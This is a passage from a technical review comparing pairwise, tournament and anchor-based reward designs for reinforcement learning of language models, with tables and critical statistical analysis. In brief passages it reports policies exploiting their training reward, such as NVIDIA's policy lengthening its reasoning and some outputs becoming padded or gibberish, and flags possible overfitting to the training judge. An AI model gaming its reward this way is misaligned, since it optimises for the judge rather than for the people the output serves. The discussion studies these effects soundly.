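A knockout tournament among eight responses takes seven matches, but the draw matters. If the two best responses meet in the first round, one of them finishes in the bottom half. Sports organisers avoid this by seeding the strongest players apart. Zhang and colleagues do the same in *ArenaRL*, where preliminary matches provide the seeds. For a group of eight, the procedure has five steps:

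1. The policy writes one response by greedy decoding and samples the other seven at a temperature of 0.8.
2. The judge compares each sampled response with the greedy one and scores both. The greedy response's seeding score is its average over the seven matches.
3. Software sorts the responses by score and numbers them from seed 1 to seed 8.
4. In the first round, seed 1 meets seed 8, seed 2 meets seed 7, seed 3 meets seed 6 and seed 4 meets seed 5. Winners advance, and the bracket keeps the top two seeds apart until the final.
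5. Responses that last longer finish higher. Among those that go out in the same round, the order depends on the total of their scores so far.

The tournament has seven preliminary matches and seven knockout matches. The judge reads each pair in both orders and adds up the scores, so 14 matches take 28 calls. With N responses and ranks from 0 for the best to N − 1 for the worst, the reward is

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Rank}(y_i)}{N-1}$$

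With eight responses, the rewards are always 1, 6/7, 5/7 and so on down to 0. These are the win rates that a round robin would produce with a perfectly consistent judge.

The tournament still uses numerical scores, though. Four of the eight responses lose in the first round, and their total scores alone rank them fifth to eighth. They earned those scores partly against different opponents, so lenient scoring in one match can move a response up several places.

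### ArenaRL's experiments

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to plan trips with map, train and flight tools. They first fine-tuned the model on examples, then compared five kinds of tournament using groups of eight responses. The Swiss-system tournament has three rounds, each pairing responses with the same record. In double elimination, a response is eliminated after two losses, and the initial draw was random. The results are win rates against plans from strong commercial models, averaged over two judges and five kinds of travel query.

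| Tournament | Matches for eight responses | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | 16.4 |
| Greedy response against each of the others | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5 |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination performs almost as well as the round robin with half as many matches. But its advantage over playing only the seven preliminary matches comes entirely from searches for nearby places, where its win rate was 69.9 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for the preliminary matches alone. On the other four kinds of query, seeded single elimination averages 23.2 percent, the preliminary matches alone 24.4 and the round robin 24.5. Each kind has only 50 test queries, so a single win rate can easily be off by 7 points. The experiment shows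 that several tournament designs work, but it gives little reason to prefer one.

Group size seems to matter more. Under seeded single elimination, the average win rate rose from 20.8 percent with groups of two to 32.5 percent with groups of eight and 41.8 percent with groups of 16. Larger groups give the policy more chances to produce an unusually good plan and give the judge more plans to compare.

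The main experiment compares ArenaRL with GRPO and GSPO, both of which used sample-wise scores. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that works with the probability of a whole response instead of single tokens. The tasks were travel planning, web research, and writing without tools. ArenaRL used groups of eight for web research. The win rate for web research counts only the queries for which the policy finished an answer.

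| Training | Travel win rate (%) | Research win rate (%) | Research queries finished (%) | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 72.2 |
| GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 73.6 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21 | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 80.3 |

The differences are large, but for the two tasks with tools they do not isolate the effect of comparison. ArenaRL's judge read the policy's reasoning and tool calls as well as its answer, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO read only the answer. The evaluation also graded reasoning and tool calls, so only ArenaRL was trained on everything the evaluation measured. On the research task, much of the improvement comes from finishing more often, since the other policies often ran out of context. GRPO's win rate there is based on only 17 answers.

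One of the two evaluation judges, Qwen3-Max, was also the training judge. Zhang and colleagues report that the automatic verdicts agreed with human ones in 73.9 percent of cases, and take this as evidence against overfitting to the judge. This agreement makes overfitting less likely to explain the whole gain, but it could still explain part of it.

Writing is the closest of the three tasks to fiction and role-play, and the comparison is fairer because no tools are involved. On the literature and arts part of WritingBench, ArenaRL scored 75.0 and GRPO scored 66.8. On heuristic text generation in HelloBench, which includes continuing stories, ArenaRL scored 91.3 and GRPO scored 83.8. On open-ended questions, both scored 79.1. The evaluators scored each text on its own, so the policy trained on comparisons also did better under sample-wise scoring. These results are the strongest evidence for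 ArenaRL on subjective tasks, although language models did the scoring.

### Repeated tournaments in small groups

A designer can run several tournaments with random draws and add up the results, instead of seeding a single tournament. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) shuffle the eight responses before each round and divide them into small groups. The judge picks the winners of each group, and each winner gets one point and advances. Each response's reward is its total points after M tournaments, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Every response in the required format gets a further point.

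Yang and colleagues tried two versions. In the first, responses compete in pairs and one advances from each match, so the three rounds have four, two and one matches. The champion earns three points and half the responses earn none. In the second, responses compete in groups of four and the judge picks two winners from each. The first round has two groups and the second has one, so the tournament ends with two joint winners after three judge calls, compared with seven for pairs.

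Repeating the tournament reduces the effect of unlucky draws. When responses compete in pairs, the second-best response has a 1 in 7 chance of meeting the best one in the first round and earning nothing. The chance of this happening in each of three tournaments is 1 in 343.

Repeating the tournament, however, doesn't make the rewards converge to round-robin win rates. If the judge always picks the better of two responses, the best response earns 3 points in every tournament, while the second-best averages 1.43 and the third-best averages 1. The resulting advantages favour the best response much more strongly than round-robin win rates would.

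| Place in true order | Advantage, round robin | Advantage, many tournaments with pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.21 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 |

A difference in results between these two designs could therefore come from the shape of the reward as well as its accuracy. Training with the repeated tournament mostly pushes the policy towards the best response, while the round robin also pushes it considerably towards the second and third.

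The number of judge calls for a group of eight varies widely between designs.

| Design | Calls, one order | Calls, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Whole group in one prompt | 1 | 2 |
| Random pairs | 4 | 8 |
| One score per response | 8 | – |
| Ring | 8 | 16 |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 28 |
| Tournament with pairs, once | 7 | 14 |
| Tournament with pairs, three times | 21 | 42 |
| Tournament with groups of four, once | 3 | 6 |
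| Tournament with groups of four, eight times | 24 | 48 |
| Round robin | 28 | 56 |

ArenaRL judges each pair it compares in both orders, so for eight responses it takes as many calls as a round robin that judges each pair once. The saving appears in larger groups. For 16 responses, with both orders judged, seeded single elimination takes 60 calls and a round robin takes 240. Yang and colleagues judge each pair in only one order and rely on shuffling to even out position effects.

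Calls also differ in size, because a prompt with four research reports is about twice as long as one with two. Sample-wise scoring can also take many calls. Some of Yang and colleagues' sample-wise runs made a separate call for each of a rubric's five to seven items, or 40 to 56 calls for eight responses.

### Results on Deep Research Bench

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to search the web and write long reports, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. They tested the policy on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of open-ended research tasks, and used the same judge model to score it. Before training, the policy scored 32.13.

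| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, one score per rubric item | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO, one score per rubric item | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Round robin | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Best of ten tournament settings | 52.28 | 55.09 |

The policy improved faster when trained with comparative rewards. After one epoch, the round robin was ahead of every sample-wise method, including two versions of Dr. GRPO that scored 35.95 and 36.97. After two epochs, GDPO, which scores each response separately, had caught up. GDPO normalises the scores for each rubric item within the group before adding them, so the result suggests that some of the weakness of sample-wise rewards comes from how GRPO combines the scores. GDPO needed more judge calls than the round robin, but each call contained only one response.

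The best tournament beat the round robin by 4.52 points, the improvement given in the paper's abstract, and GDPO by 4.38. But Yang and colleagues tried ten settings, and the full results look erratic.

| Tournaments per group | Pairs, one epoch | Pairs, two epochs | Groups of four, one epoch | Groups of four, two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
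| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

With pairs, the score after one epoch was 52.28 with three tournaments and 46.33 with four. By the end of the second epoch, the run with three had lost 4.5 points and the run with four had gained 8.7. The score therefore didn't rise steadily and then level off as the number of tournaments increased, even though more tournaments should make the reward more accurate.

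Yang and colleagues suggest that these patterns arise because pairs suit the early stage of training, when responses differ widely, and larger groups help later. That may be partly true, but each result comes from a single training run, and chance is a simpler explanation for the reversals. Repeated evaluation of the same trained models gave almost identical scores, with standard deviations of 0.1 or less, so any chance variation must come mainly from training.

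If the number of tournaments made no real difference, the spread across the ten settings would roughly measure how much results vary between runs. Their standard deviation is 3.9 points after one epoch and 3.1 after two. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, as large as the lead of the best tournament. Choosing the best of ten runs also overstates the method's performance, because the best of ten equally good runs typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. The mean of all ten settings after two epochs is 51.8, only about a point above GDPO and the round robin.

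The lead over ordinary GRPO is more secure. After two epochs, even the worst tournament scored 46.04, compared with 41.20 for GRPO. Tournaments also beat GRPO in every setting that Yang and colleagues tried with a smaller policy or a different judge, although those experiments did not include GDPO or the round robin.

To check for overfitting to the judge, Yang and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-30B, evaluate the policies from the end of the first epoch. Four tournament settings scored between 38.6 and 43.1, ahead of the round robin at 35.5 and GDPO at 33.5. The best number of tournaments changed with the evaluator, which is further reason not to read much into the choice of setting. GRPO with rubric items had been the best sample-wise method under the training judge, but it scored 24.2 under the new evaluator, the lowest of any trained policy. These results favour the tournaments, but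 they predate the epoch in which GDPO caught up.

On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers, the sample-wise methods scored 48.2 to 50.6, the round robin 51.7 and the tournaments 51.1 to 52.5. The comparative methods again scored higher, but by a much smaller margin, and there was no clear difference between them.

The savings in time are clearer than the differences in quality. Training took 88.6 hours with the round robin, 67.8 with three tournaments per group and 59.7 with one. The sample-wise runs averaged 11.5 hours. The number of calls cannot explain most of that gap, because going from one tournament to four added 21 calls per prompt but only 13.4 hours. Longer responses or the wait between rounds may account for the rest.

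### Pairwise judging in production models

Several developers already use pairwise judging to train models they release. NVIDIA used its ring of comparisons in the stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano*'s training that uses human preferences to improve general helpfulness. The judge is a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that NVIDIA trained by reinforcement learning to reproduce people's scores and rankings, showing it every training pair in both orders.

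In NVIDIA's first runs with comparative rewards, the policy's reasoning before each answer quickly got longer, although the judge read only the answer. NVIDIA then added a bonus for responses shorter than others in their group, and a further bonus for the shortest one if its quality was near the top. With these bonuses, verbosity fell by 30 percent during training without a loss of accuracy.

A few months later, NVIDIA went back to the full round robin in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), where a similar judge compares all pairs of responses to each prompt to get a high-quality training signal. A developer of NVIDIA's size evidently has the compute for the extra calls.

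According to Moonshot AI's description of its Kimi K2 model, the policy acts as its own critic on tasks without checkable answers, such as writing a research report. Rewards from tasks with checkable answers keep the critic up to date as the policy changes. According to a summary of the technical report, *Kimi K2*, the critic ranks responses by comparing them in pairs against several sets of rubrics, some written by human annotators.

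A policy that judges its own responses doesn't need a separate judge model, but its verdicts can drift during training. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured this in programming agents that compared pairs of their own correct solutions. Every ten training steps, a larger model, Kimi K2.5, judged 200 of the same pairs. Agreement, measured by F1 score (1 is perfect), was mostly between 0.6 and 0.7 and declined somewhat late in training, while the agents' performance continued to improve.

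## Comparison with reference and stored responses

Tournament rewards depend partly on which responses happen to be paired. A designer can remove this source of chance by having the judge compare every response with the same opponent, which takes only one comparison per response. The opponent can be a member of the group or an anchor, meaning a reference response from outside it.

A single opponent gives a coarse reward, though. Suppose the four Sun Wukong replies are each compared with a fifth reply that is worse than B but better than C. A and B win, C and D lose, and GRPO gives them advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, however much better A is than B. If the fifth reply is worse than D, all four win, so their advantages are all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

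The same problem affects benchmarks that compare every model with one anchor. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) tested 22 anchors on Arena-Hard-v2.0. The best and worst models made poor anchors because they won or lost nearly every comparison. The choice of anchor mattered about as much as the choice of judge.

### A random member of the group

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), which picks one response from the group at random as a temporary reference. The judge compares the group's responses with this reference. A response that wins gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. The update uses these values directly, without subtracting a mean or dividing by a standard deviation.

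If A to D are the whole group, their average advantages over all possible opponents are 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1, which are proportional to those from a round robin. The advantages in a single step can differ greatly from these averages. If A is the reference, B, C and D all get −1, and if D is the reference, A, B and C all get +1.

Jia and colleagues say BRPO needs no normalisation because the advantages average zero. That is roughly true over many random choices of reference, but not within each group. The formula also pulls the average below zero because it gives −1 for a tie and, if the judge reads a pair several times, gives +1 only to a response that wins every reading.

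To avoid one-sided groups, BRPO drops a prompt if too many of its advantages have the same sign. In a group of 16, the limit is 12. With a perfectly consistent judge, a reference from the top three or the bottom three would always put the group over this limit, so BRPO would drop about 40 percent of prompts. In the remaining groups, the three best responses would always get +1, and the policy would never learn which of them was best. A noisier judge would weaken both effects.

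Jia and colleagues first considered using a good response from an earlier group as the reference. They rejected the idea because the policy would soon improve and would then be learning from comparisons with a response weaker than its own.

### Writing-Zero's results

The policy in the main experiment was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model that had not been fine-tuned on example texts. The judge was a model of the same size, trained on about 10,000 pairs of Chinese writing. Given two texts, it writes a critique and then scores each from 0 to 10. For comparison, Jia and colleagues trained the same policy with GRPO and a conventional reward model. They repeated both runs with a model they had already fine-tuned on examples.

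They tested the policies on the public benchmark WritingBench and on 211 in-house requests, which a separate reward model scored.

| Starting model | Training | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| | GRPO, sample-wise scores | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| | BRPO | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Fine-tuned | none | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| | GRPO, sample-wise scores | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| | BRPO | 8.68 | 3.93 |

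BRPO wins on the in-house test but loses to sample-wise scoring on WritingBench. Jia and colleagues discount the sample-wise policy's WritingBench score of 8.87 because some of its responses had turned into gibberish early in training. Its responses were also 45 percent longer than the BRPO policy's, with seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. But Jia and colleagues report no such collapse in the fine-tuned model, where sample-wise scoring also won on WritingBench.

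People compared the fine-tuned policies on 166 requests. They preferred BRPO to the starting model in 47 cases and the starting model in 13, which is clear evidence of improvement. Against the policy trained on sample-wise scores, BRPO won 28, lost 18 and tied 120. If people had no overall preference between these two policies, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly one time in five.

Training with the judge produced less padded writing than training with the conventional reward model, even though the judge was less accurate. On two sets of writing preferences, the judge agreed with the labels on 57.5 and 54.8 percent of pairs, while the conventional model, which had learned from far more data, agreed on 64.7 and 62.8 percent. Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is therefore an incomplete guide to how a reward will work in training. Comparison alone may not explain the less padded writing,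 because the judge also wrote critiques and the two runs used different algorithms.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later replaced the win-or-lose signal with a graded one. The judge lists the differences between a response and the reference, writes weighted criteria for that pair and rates the response on each criterion from −2 to 2. The reward is the weighted average of these ratings plus points for requirements that a program can check. The resulting policy averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge applied the same principles to one response at a time and 68.4 with a conventional reward model. About half of the 1.9-point gain over judging one response at a time came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, the policy trained with the comparative reward scored lowest of the three.

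### Fixed anchors and the moving target

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues make the opposite choice and take the opponents from a fixed reference policy. They sample n anchors for each prompt before training. The reward for response i is its number of wins against them, multiplied by a constant:

$$r_i = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}(y_i \succ a_k)$$

They call this anchor-guided ranking. Their other method, self-competitive ranking, runs a round robin within the group and gives the same constant for each win. α is 0.1 in both methods.

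Their case for anchors is that opponents drawn from the current policy change during training. Suppose a reply beats six of the seven others in its group early in training. Later, when the policy writes better replies, the same reply might beat only two of seven, and its reward would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. Against fixed anchors and with a consistent judge, its reward would stay the same.

Wang and colleagues express this by splitting the gradient of the expected reward, the direction in which a change to the policy's weights θ raises it fastest, into two terms:

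$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r\big]$$

The first term makes high-reward responses more likely. The second describes how the reward changes as the policy changes. The second term is zero when the anchors are fixed but nonzero when the opponents come from the policy. Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting drift in the reward makes training less stable.

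The argument is weaker for GRPO than it looks, because GRPO treats the rewards as given numbers and never computes the second term. Subtracting the group's mean also cancels any drop in reward that the whole group shares. Even with a perfect, unchanging quality score, a text's advantage would fall as the rest of its group improved.

When both sides of a comparison come from the same policy, the expected win rate is always one half, however good the policy is, so the two terms of its gradient cancel exactly. GRPO uses only the first term, so it trains the policy to beat its current version. This target changes as the policy changes, but there are always some responses that win and some that lose.

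### When every response beats every anchor

Fixed anchors can lose this property. Once all eight responses beat all eight anchors, every reward is 0.8 and GRPO gets no training signal from the group. The signal deteriorates before that point. If the responses win 63 of the 64 comparisons, seven get a reward of 0.8 and one gets 0.7, which GRPO turns into advantages of 0.38 and −2.65. The whole update then depends on the verdict in the one lost comparison, which may be mistaken.

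Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the strength of a fixed opponent matters in *Elo-Evolve*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on wins and losses against stored responses from different models. In one run, they used a pool of three models with Elo ratings, as in chess, and usually chose the one rated closest to the policy, so the opponents got stronger as the policy improved. The table gives win rates after 500 training steps on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general requests. The last column corrects for the evaluator's bias toward long answers.

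| Opponent in training | Win rate (%) | Corrected for length (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.4 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.2 | 35.6 |
| Pool of three models | 51.2 | 38.0 |
| None, sample-wise scores | 49.0 | 37.4 |

With the weakest opponent, the uncorrected win rate peaked at 39.8 percent after 300 steps and then fell, as one would expect if the policy had become better than the opponent. After correction for length, the three fixed opponents gave almost equal win rates. Zhao and colleagues gave no reward to a response more than 300 words longer than the opponent's, so part of the uncorrected difference may come from the length of the opponents' answers. The pool gave the highest corrected win rate, but it was only 0.6 points ahead of sample-wise scoring.

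### RankBuffer's ordered store

*RankBuffer* (2026) keeps an ordered list of anchors for each prompt and updates it during training. Four anchors, from a₁ (the worst) to a₄ (the best), divide the scale into five intervals. The judge places each new response separately, reading it with the anchors and choosing the interval where it belongs. If several responses land in the same interval, another call ranks them against each other.

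Suppose the policy writes eight replies for Sun Wukong, A to H, and the judge places them as follows.

| Interval | Replies, best first | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Above a₄ | A, B | 1, 0.71 |
| Between a₃ and a₄ | C, D, E | 0.43, 0.14, −0.14 |
| Between a₂ and a₃ | F, G | −0.43, −0.71 |
| Between a₁ and a₂ | H | −1 |
| Below a₁ | none | – |

Placing the replies takes eight calls. Three intervals hold more than one reply, so ordering them takes three more. Joining the intervals gives the complete order, and a reply ranked above q of the others gets the reward

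$$r = -1 + \frac{2q}{G-1}$$

The rewards are evenly spaced, like ArenaRL's, so GRPO turns both into the same advantages.

RankBuffer then updates the list. A is the best reply above a₄, so it becomes the new top anchor. The interval between a₃ and a₄ holds three replies, enough for the middle one, D, to become an anchor too. The list is now a₁, a₂, a₃, D, a₄, A. When the policy answers this prompt again in the next epoch, the judge will have seven intervals to choose from. RankBuffer also removes any inner anchor whose neighbouring intervals have stayed empty for three epochs.

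If all eight replies had been better than a₄, RRC's anchors would have given them equal rewards. RankBuffer would have put them all in the top interval, ranked them in one call and assigned the usual rewards from −1 to 1. The best reply would then have extended the scale upwards. In practice, the anchor lists grew from four anchors to an average of 7.5 over four epochs. Responses added at the top made up 71 percent of the anchors in the highest tenth of the scale after the first epoch and 82 percent by the fourth.

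This solves the problem of outgrown anchors but does not give the policy a fixed standard. The reward depends only on a reply's position within its group, so A gets a reward of 1 whether it ranks above a₄ or below a₁. The anchors only help the judge sort the replies.

### Counting the comparisons

Wang and colleagues present anchoring as the more efficient of their two methods. They say the number of comparisons in a round robin among m responses grows like m log m, but their own formula, m(m−1)/2, grows with the square of m. Anchoring with n anchors takes m × n comparisons, which is fewer only if n is less than (m−1)/2. For eight responses, that means at most three anchors. Their main experiments used eight, which takes 64 comparisons, while a round robin takes 28.

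| Design | Calls for 8 responses | Calls for 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One reference from the group | 7 | 15 |
| RankBuffer with four anchors | 9–12 | 17–21 |
| Three anchors | 24 | 48 |
| Round robin | 28 | 120 |
| Eight anchors | 64 | 128 |

The run with anchors made more comparisons than the round robin but took less time to train, 10.6 hours against 13.2. Wang and colleagues ran the judge's calls in parallel and overlapped them with the policy's training. Having the judge read each pair eight times added only 1.2 hours with anchors and 2 hours with the round robin, so the number of calls evidently had little influence on training time and does not explain why the run with anchors was faster.

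### RRC's results

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 general requests, with a judge of the same size. In the runs with voting, the judge read each pair eight times and the majority decided. The round robin with voting also repaired cycles in the judge's preferences.

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 |
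| Judge's probability | 35.8 | 48.3 |
| Round robin | 38.7 | 56.6 |
| Anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| Round robin with voting | 40.0 | 57.8 |
| Anchors with voting | 41.3 | 59.8 |

The AlpacaEval 2 win rates have a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so the anchors' lead over the round robin on that benchmark could easily be due to chance. With a smaller judge and no voting, the round robin was slightly ahead, at 36.4 percent to 35.8 percent. These results give little support to the claim that a moving target harms training.

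Both methods clearly beat the baseline that uses the judge's probability, but that baseline also compares each response with an opponent that changes during training, in its case the current policy's greedy response. The experiment therefore compares using one opponent with using seven or eight, and probabilities with counts of wins. The probabilities are also mostly close to 0 or 1, as is usual when a judge reasons before giving its verdict. When Wang and colleagues trained a similar judge to rate single responses, 88 percent of its probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

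Extra judging does not account for the gain. Wang and colleagues gave the probability method as many calls to the smaller judge as the ranking methods had. It reached 32.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2 with majority voting and 30.1 percent with averaged probabilities. Repeated calls make the result against one opponent more certain, but they can't show how a response would do against others. Adding anchors did help, and most of the benefit came from the first 8 to 16. Performance levelled off or fell slightly with 256 anchors.

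### A comparison across methods

*RankBuffer* includes the broadest comparison. It trains a Qwen3-8B policy on 1,000 prompts for four epochs. The prompts and RankBuffer's first anchors came from Nectar, a public dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The score is the mean over AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard v2, WildBench v2 and WritingBench. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, discards prompts whose responses all get the same reward.

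| Method | Mean score | Judge calls (thousands) | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRC, round robin | 57.71 | 104 | 201 |
| ArenaRL | 57.47 | 101 | 155 |
| RankBuffer | 57.27 | 37 | 89 |
| Tournament-GRPO | 56.82 | 84 | 157 |
| DAPO, sample-wise | 53.44 | 31 | 24 |
| GRPO, sample-wise | 53.06 | 31 | 25 |
| RRC, anchors | 51.61 | 219 | – |
| GDPO, sample-wise | 48.63 | 144 | 87 |

(The published token count for RRC's anchors is identical to the round robin's, to the last digit, despite twice as many calls. It is probably a misprint.)

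RankBuffer scored 3.83 points more than DAPO, the best sample-wise method, and almost matched the round robin with 44 percent as many judge tokens. It made a similar number of judge calls to sample-wise scoring but used 3.7 times as many tokens as DAPO, because every placement prompt contains all the anchors. GDPO used about as many tokens as RankBuffer and scored far lower, so the extra tokens do not explain RankBuffer's result by themselves.

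The 37,000 calls average about nine per group, and eight of those place the responses. So typically only one or two intervals held several responses, which suggests that the responses bunched together. Much of the ordering must have come from ranking several responses in one prompt. Without this local ranking, the score fell to 54.34.

More than half of RankBuffer's lead over DAPO comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the scores were 82.8 and 74.2. On WritingBench, the benchmark closest to creative writing, they were 67.3 and 66.1. The training judge also scored the benchmarks, so overfitting to it is again possible. *MatrixReward* (2026) offers some support from other experiments, in which RRC's round robin averaged 61.79 on four benchmarks and DAPO averaged 56.09.

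The anchored version of RRC did worse than ordinary GRPO, although it had slightly outperformed the round robin in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. The likely reason is that its anchors for this comparison were the seven Nectar responses rather than samples from a reference policy. In RankBuffer's lists, the policy's responses often ranked above all seven within the first epoch, so the responses in many groups probably won nearly all their comparisons.

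Freezing RankBuffer's lists after the first epoch gave a similar result. It lowered the score from 57.27 to 55.01 when the initial anchors came from Nectar, but raised it from 55.34 to 56.54 when they were the policy's own early responses. Differences of this size may be due to chance, since changing the number of initial anchors also moved the score by up to two points, in no consistent direction. But both comparisons suggest fixed anchors can work if they start close to the policy's own level.

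## What a ranking loses: the size of quality differences

*RankBuffer*, ArenaRL and a round robin with a consistent judge all rank the responses in a group and space the rewards evenly by rank. They rely on the premise that training needs only the order of the responses.

With G responses, the one in place k gets a rank reward of (G − k)/(G − 1). These rewards have a mean of 1/2 and a variance of (G + 1)/(12(G − 1)), so GRPO's advantage for place k is

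$$A_k = (G+1-2k)\sqrt{\frac{3}{G^2-1}}$$

For four responses, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The formula uses only the size of the group and each response's rank, so these values are the same whether the differences in quality are large or tiny.

### Where the order misleads

Suppose the policy writes four new replies for Sun Wukong. Three are very good, and in the fourth he talks like a customer-service assistant.

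| Reply | Quality | Advantage from quality | Advantage from rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.54 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.20 | −1.73 | −1.34 |

C is almost as good as A and far above the group's mean of 0.72, but training on the ranking makes C less likely. The opposite error occurs when one reply is much better than the others. With qualities of 0.80, 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20, the second reply is well below the mean, but its rank gives it an advantage of 0.45.

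Humour seems to produce groups of this second kind. *HumorGen* (2026), which trains models to write jokes, computes advantages from Elo ratings. The median advantage is −0.48 because a few outstanding candidates pull up the mean. Computing advantages from ranks instead moves the median to 0. The paper's initial reason for keeping the ratings was that ranks discard information about how strong the preferences are.

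Suppose all four replies are equally good. Any order the judge gives them is arbitrary, but the advantages are still 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the policy gets a full-strength update that contains no information about quality.

GRPO has a related fault when scores are noisy, the "illusory advantage" that Wang and colleagues describe in *Pref-GRPO*. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that GRPO keeps only the sign of the reward difference in groups of two. Scores and ranks therefore produce identical updates in those groups.

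In larger groups, a developer who uses scores can reduce the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, this change made the policy's answers both better and more varied. It doesn't help with rank rewards, because their standard deviation is 0.37 in every group of four, so the change would only multiply all the advantages by the same constant.

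### How much the order keeps

The loss depends on how quality is distributed within a group. If quality is normally distributed, the correlation between rank and quality in a large group is √(3/π), or about 0.98, so a correct ranking loses very little. In the group with one terrible reply, the correlation is 0.79. Under the noise model, separate scores for that group would correlate with quality this weakly only if their noise were about 0.23. With noise of 0.05, their correlation would be 0.99, so they would track quality better than a correct ranking.

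The result is reversed for replies with qualities of 0.82, 0.80, 0.79 and 0.75, where a perfect ranking has a correlation of 0.96 with quality and scores with noise of 0.05 have a correlation of only 0.45. The premise is therefore a good approximation when the replies in a group are similar in quality and the judge can order them, but a poor one when the group has an outlier.

In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of discarding the distances between scores while keeping the same reward model. They ranked each group of eight responses by score and replaced GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced ones, from 2 for the best to −2 for the worst. They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes this way to summarise posts and to chat, and GPT-5 compared their outputs with those of policies trained with ordinary GRPO. At the end of training, the policies trained on ranks won 54 percent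 of comparisons on average, and between 49 and 59 percent depending on model size, task and sampling temperature.

Losing the distances evidently did no harm there, but the small gain may have another cause. In groups of eight, the new advantages are typically 31 percent larger than GRPO's. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel much of a uniform increase, but the penalty for drifting from the reference model would still have less relative weight. Choi and colleagues do report that their policies drifted faster. A GRPO run with its advantages scaled up by 31 percent would show how much of the gain comes from the ranking.

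A correct order isn't enough for fast training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training slows when a reward model gives likely responses nearly equal rewards, however accurately it orders them. In one experiment, they treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy trained on the squeezed scores improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models that ordered only 59 to 66 percent of the policy's response pairs correctly.

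Rank rewards avoid this problem because they are always well spread out. But the formula creates that spread, so it is just as wide when the responses are equally good. Razin and colleagues note that a correct order is all that matters for best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several responses and keeps the top one.

### Trade-offs between prompts

A ranking also doesn't show which prompts matter most. Suppose an update would fix a dangerous error in a medical answer but make two other answers slightly less elegant. Counting wins would favour the original policy two to one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm can reliably make such choices from the order of responses alone. Two developers may agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their rankings would be identical, so an algorithm would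 have to choose the same policy for both.

To measure the size of preferences, Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for about 25,000 pairs. For example, one large amount was for replacing a response that consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", while a small one was for a more formal explanation of the nuclear family. Labellers estimated that naming an amount took 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing the better response.

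They then trained one policy with DPO, which uses only the choices, and another with a version of DPO that uses the amounts. The policies favoured the preferred response in 51.1 and 51.6 percent of held-out pairs, respectively. Weighting each pair by its amount raised these figures to 52.8 and 56.7 percent. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, at 66.7 percent compared with 55.6 percent.

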